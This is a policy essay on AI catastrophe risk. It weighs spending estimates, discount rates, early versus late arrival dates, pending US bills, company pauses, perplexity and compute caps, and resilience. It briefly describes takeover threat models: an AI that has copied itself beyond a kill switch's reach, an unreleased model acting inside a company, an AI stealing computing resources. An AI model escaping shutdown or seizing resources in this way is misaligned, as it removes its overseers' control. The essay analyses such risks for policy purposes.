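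The 5% is roughly what removing the whole 1% risk would be worth. If the money removed only a fifth of the risk, the limit would be about 1% of GDP a year. If no research or regulation could reduce the risk, the right amount to spend would be zero, however large the risk. Jones therefore built a model in which the effectiveness of spending can vary. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (around $300 billion for the United States) was justified, even without giving any value to future generations.

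Hinton's lower figure, 10% over thirty years, works out to about 0.35% a year if the risk is constant. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 29 million expected deaths a year, nearly half as many as the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. The number averages a small chance that everyone dies with a large chance that nobody does. A policy that reduced the annual risk by a hundredth would save about 290,000 lives a year on average. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller would start from about 29,000 expected deaths a year, compared with over a million from road accidents.

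Economists usually count a benefit for less if it comes later. At a discount rate r, a benefit t years away is worth 1/(1 + r)^t of what it would be worth today. American agencies have traditionally used rates of 3% and 7%, which give very different results over long periods:

| Years until the catastrophe | Value of preventing it at 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 82% |
| 10 | 74% | 51% |
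| 30 | 41% | 13% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.1% |

The choice between a 3% and a 7% discount rate hardly matters if a catastrophe is expected within three years. If it is expected in thirty years, the 7% rate cuts the justified spending to about an eighth of the undiscounted amount, which could still be a lot of money. If the risk is instead spread evenly over the thirty years, the average discount is smaller, and prevention keeps 66% of its value at 3% and 43% at 7%.

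Discounting deaths like this is debatable. One reason to discount money is that people can invest it and have more later, but a life saved in 2056 isn't obviously worth less than one saved in 2029. However, people who die in 2056 instead of 2029 will have lived 27 years longer, so it seems reasonable to give some preference to preventing earlier deaths even without a discount rate.

### Early and late dates

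A government that expects the danger after 2050 has time for slow projects, such as funding basic research into how neural networks work, training inspectors for a new agency and negotiating treaties. None of this helps much if the danger comes in 2028, when a student who starts a doctorate in alignment now might still be three years from finishing. A government that expects the danger within three years would focus on protecting models from theft, limiting the training of new ones and giving officials emergency powers.

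*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes one measure suited to early dates. The bill, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. Companies could comply fairly quickly, but this ability would be of little use against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

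Some people argue for concentrating on early arrival even if it isn't the most likely case. Only people working now can help if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, while a 2045 arrival would give people in the 2030s years to prepare with better knowledge and tools. The risk is probably also higher if it arrives early.

One argument against basing policy on an early date is that people may be able to do little in two years. Another is that some slow projects have to start now to be ready even if advanced AI arrives late. Finally, if governments impose drastic limits in 2027 and nothing has happened by 2032, voters may not listen to the next warning, which might be correct.

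Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. It expects dangerous AI to arrive either within three years, in which case the risk is 20%, or in about twenty years, in which case the risk is 10%. The security programme takes a year to set up and cuts the risk by a tenth, whenever AI arrives. The research programme takes ten years and cuts the risk by a quarter, but only if AI arrives late.

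| Chance of early arrival | Risk removed by security | Risk removed by research |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 40% | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 70% | 1.7 points | 0.75 points |

At 40%, early arrival accounts for 8 of the 14 points of risk, but research is still the slightly better choice because the government can do more about the other 6. The division of effort should therefore depend on how much each programme would achieve, as well as on how much of the risk is early. With numbers this uncertain, a government that can afford both programmes should probably fund both.

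Governments may also be able to change the date. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that his group would begin by having companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, while the two governments tried hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The pause is a quick measure that would give slower ones time to take effect, so the choice between quick and slow measures is less stark than in the example.

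In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), supports slowing down but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international deal.

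The main question is how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The United States could therefore slow down alone and keep its lead if the extra work takes six months, but not if it takes ten years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if people do their jobs properly. Since no current method is known to work on superintelligence, Lifland's assumption seems safer to plan around, though his plan depends on a deal that China may not want.

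### A law that takes eighteen months to start

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that governments move slowly, and compares American political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models have gone from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies.

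This slowness matters more the sooner the risk comes. Suppose Congress passed a law today that took effect in 18 months. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over thirty years, 5% of that risk comes before the law takes effect. Christiano's September estimate was 4% in one year and 15% in three. If the other 11 percentage points are spread evenly over the second and third years, 6.75 of the 15 points, or 45% of the risk, come before the law takes effect.

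Congress hasn't passed anything yet, so the real delay would be longer. If the period starts in September 2026 and a law passes in June 2027, powers that begin at once would start nine months into the period, and provisions that take 18 months would start 27 months in.

| Time before the measure starts | Share missed if 10% falls evenly over 30 years | Share missed on Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
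| 9 months | 2.5% | 20% |
| 18 months | 5% | 45% |
| 27 months | 7.5% | 73% |

A slow law would still be useful if Christiano is right. After 18 months, 8.25 points of the risk he sees in the three years would remain, compared with 9.5 points on the thirty-year estimate, so the law could prevent nearly as much in either case. But each month of delay exposes people to far more risk under his estimate, which gives legislators a strong reason to shorten the wait and to find measures that work in the meantime.

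Companies often begin to comply before a law takes effect, so a measure may reduce the risk earlier than the table assumes. But Hinton's figure is for extinction, and a law that starts after people have lost control of AI is useless even if nobody has died yet. The 5% is therefore probably too low.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced models, that were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, a sharp change from September, when Senate negotiators had a draft that would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

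The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, which would presumably cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

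Those powers suit early dates well, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would start almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes this as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This answers part of the objection, but the Secretary could halt a dangerous model only after finding out that it was dangerous. During the first 18 months, before the evaluators arrive, the Secretary would depend heavily on what companies chose to reveal.

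Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Of the bills, it is the closest to Hinton's proposal for an approval process like the one for new drugs, in which companies must show that a system is safe. Its advantage is that a slow regulator delays the product instead of letting it through. But approval before release is a poor defence against a takeover that begins inside an AI company. Unlike a drug in storage, an unreleased model can act, and it can do research for months before any customer uses it. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use is better suited to that danger.

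Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came in July from Jay Obernolte, a Republican who worked on it with Trahan. He is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is now the only bill with support from both parties.

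None of this is close to becoming law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still asking experts for comments. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. Democrats will control that Congress, which may help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats.

The White House has moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Given Christiano's numbers, a modest measure that starts this month could be worth more than a much better one that starts in 2028. But the modest measure is easier for the next president to abandon, so it would be a weak basis for managing a danger that lasts thirty years.

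Amodei's position on legislation seems to have become stricter. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked bill Anthropic had been circulating was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. In his November essay, Amodei says the government should be able to block releases, training and internal use that present an unacceptable risk. The essay only outlines this proposal, and the details of an actual bill could weaken it considerably.

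### What the companies could do sooner

A company can stop work as soon as it decides to, without waiting for Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano called in November for companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. In particular, Christiano wants them to stop improving their algorithms until they have fixed their security, because thieves would benefit from every improvement too. He thinks the fixes could be done in six to twelve months, which would be a long pause by the industry's standards.

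OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on capability instead. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is calculated as

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. Developers would promise not to go below a certain score until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone".

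A limit of this kind doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Companies will reach it soon if capable AI is one year away, but if capable AI is thirty years away, the limit will hardly affect them for a long time. That makes it attractive while people disagree so much about dates. The right number and milestone are hard to choose, and OpenAI hasn't yet fixed either.

Perplexity is also an awkward measure. Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't cover improvements made after pretraining, so a company could keep to the limit and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could cheat. A company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, for example, and that model would presumably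 score badly on ordinary text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would welcome a limit on perplexity but think other ways of slowing down are better.

Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the essay was a sequel to his September call for a slowdown.

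The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its forecasting model. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is delayed.

Anthropic also promised a different kind of delay. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law should begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effects of this and a stricter measure:

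| Measure | Who estimated the delay | What arrives later | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after each model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait after each model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
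| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates aren't independent, because Lifland, Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. If that model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the estimates are probably all wrong.

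In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, neither the six-week delay nor the waits would add close to a year. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is scathing about the 14 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the driver should stop.

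This somewhat undervalues the six-week delay. Anthropic's main purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of good security work could be valuable even if it postponed nothing. The AI Futures model estimates how much later dangerous AI arrives, but not how much safer it is when it does. Lifland also thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice for longer ones. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Still, these steps won't give governments enough time to act, since a few extra weeks is far too little for a law with an 18-month wait.

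Larsen and Dean's cap would slow AI development enough to matter. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and from January 2027 no company could use more than 15% of its computing power to make its models more capable. In their illustration, a company starts at 64% and moves most of the difference to serving customers and to safety work. The companies would keep their chips and their revenue, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a full stop. But Larsen and Dean say that a year's delay most likely isn't enough to prevent a takeover, and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable. If governments couldn't agree on anything in that time, the cap would mostly postpone the risk by a year.

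### Whether future dangers crowd out present ones

Critics often complain that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased loan decisions, fake news and lost jobs. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that such talk serves technology companies and gets in the way of regulating present harms.

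Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

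The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which generally concerned them much more to begin with. One fear doesn't seem to have to displace another, at least over the few minutes of a survey.

The experiments are good evidence about how headlines affect readers' opinions, but they didn't test the effect of reading such headlines every day for two years. The original complaint is also partly about politicians, journalists and funders, who have limited time or money. A Senate committee that spends its autumn on rogue agents has less time for biased loan decisions, and a million dollars that a foundation gives to alignment research can't also go to a group that helps people wrongly denied benefits. Comparing committee agendas, news coverage or grants before and after the alarm of 2026 would be a better test of this part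 of the complaint.

The expected date affects how much concern about catastrophe competes with concern about present harms. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within three years has a reason to put nearly everything else aside, which is what the critics fear. Someone who expects it in thirty years can deal with present harms first and use what regulators learn from them. Outside testing, incident reports and liability for what a model does could help with both discriminatory and dangerous systems, if legislators write the rules broadly enough. The bills of late 2026 concentrate on frontier models, so they would do little about a crude scoring program that a bank has used since 2019.

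### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that policies designed to prevent a superintelligence disaster could make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Limits on who may build powerful models are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. If the limits did work, a few companies would control AI. If most hospitals and banks then relied on the same two or three models, a single flaw could hurt all of them at once.

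They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. That includes fixing vulnerable software, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents and strengthening institutions such as a free press. They also want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty about AI. They don't think anybody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, which would rule out calculations like Jones's. Resilience appeals to them partly because it is useful whether or not the pessimists are right. Better defences against computer intrusions, for example, also protect against ordinary criminals.

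Uncertainty about the risk doesn't show that the risk is small, and the same reply applies to Huang's objection to Hinton's number. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions do harm if the danger never comes, and the harm grows the longer the restrictions last. A vague estimate can justify a one-year cap on research more easily than a thirty-year cap.

Resilience works best against harm that people can recover from. It works well against Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which small failures weaken society until a shock breaks it, because each repair makes collapse less likely. Better computer security can also hinder a takeover by an AI that has to steal computers. Resilience helps much less once an AI system has gained power that people can't take back, because they then lack the means to recover.

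Building resilience is also slow, for reasons Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give. If hospitals and power companies take decades to adopt AI, they are unlikely to adopt defences against it in two years, and many of them still run software that its makers stopped updating long ago. A government that expects the danger around 2050 could reasonably rely on resilience for much of its protection. One that takes Christiano's three years seriously would have to impose some restrictions first, at least to give hospitals time to replace outdated systems.
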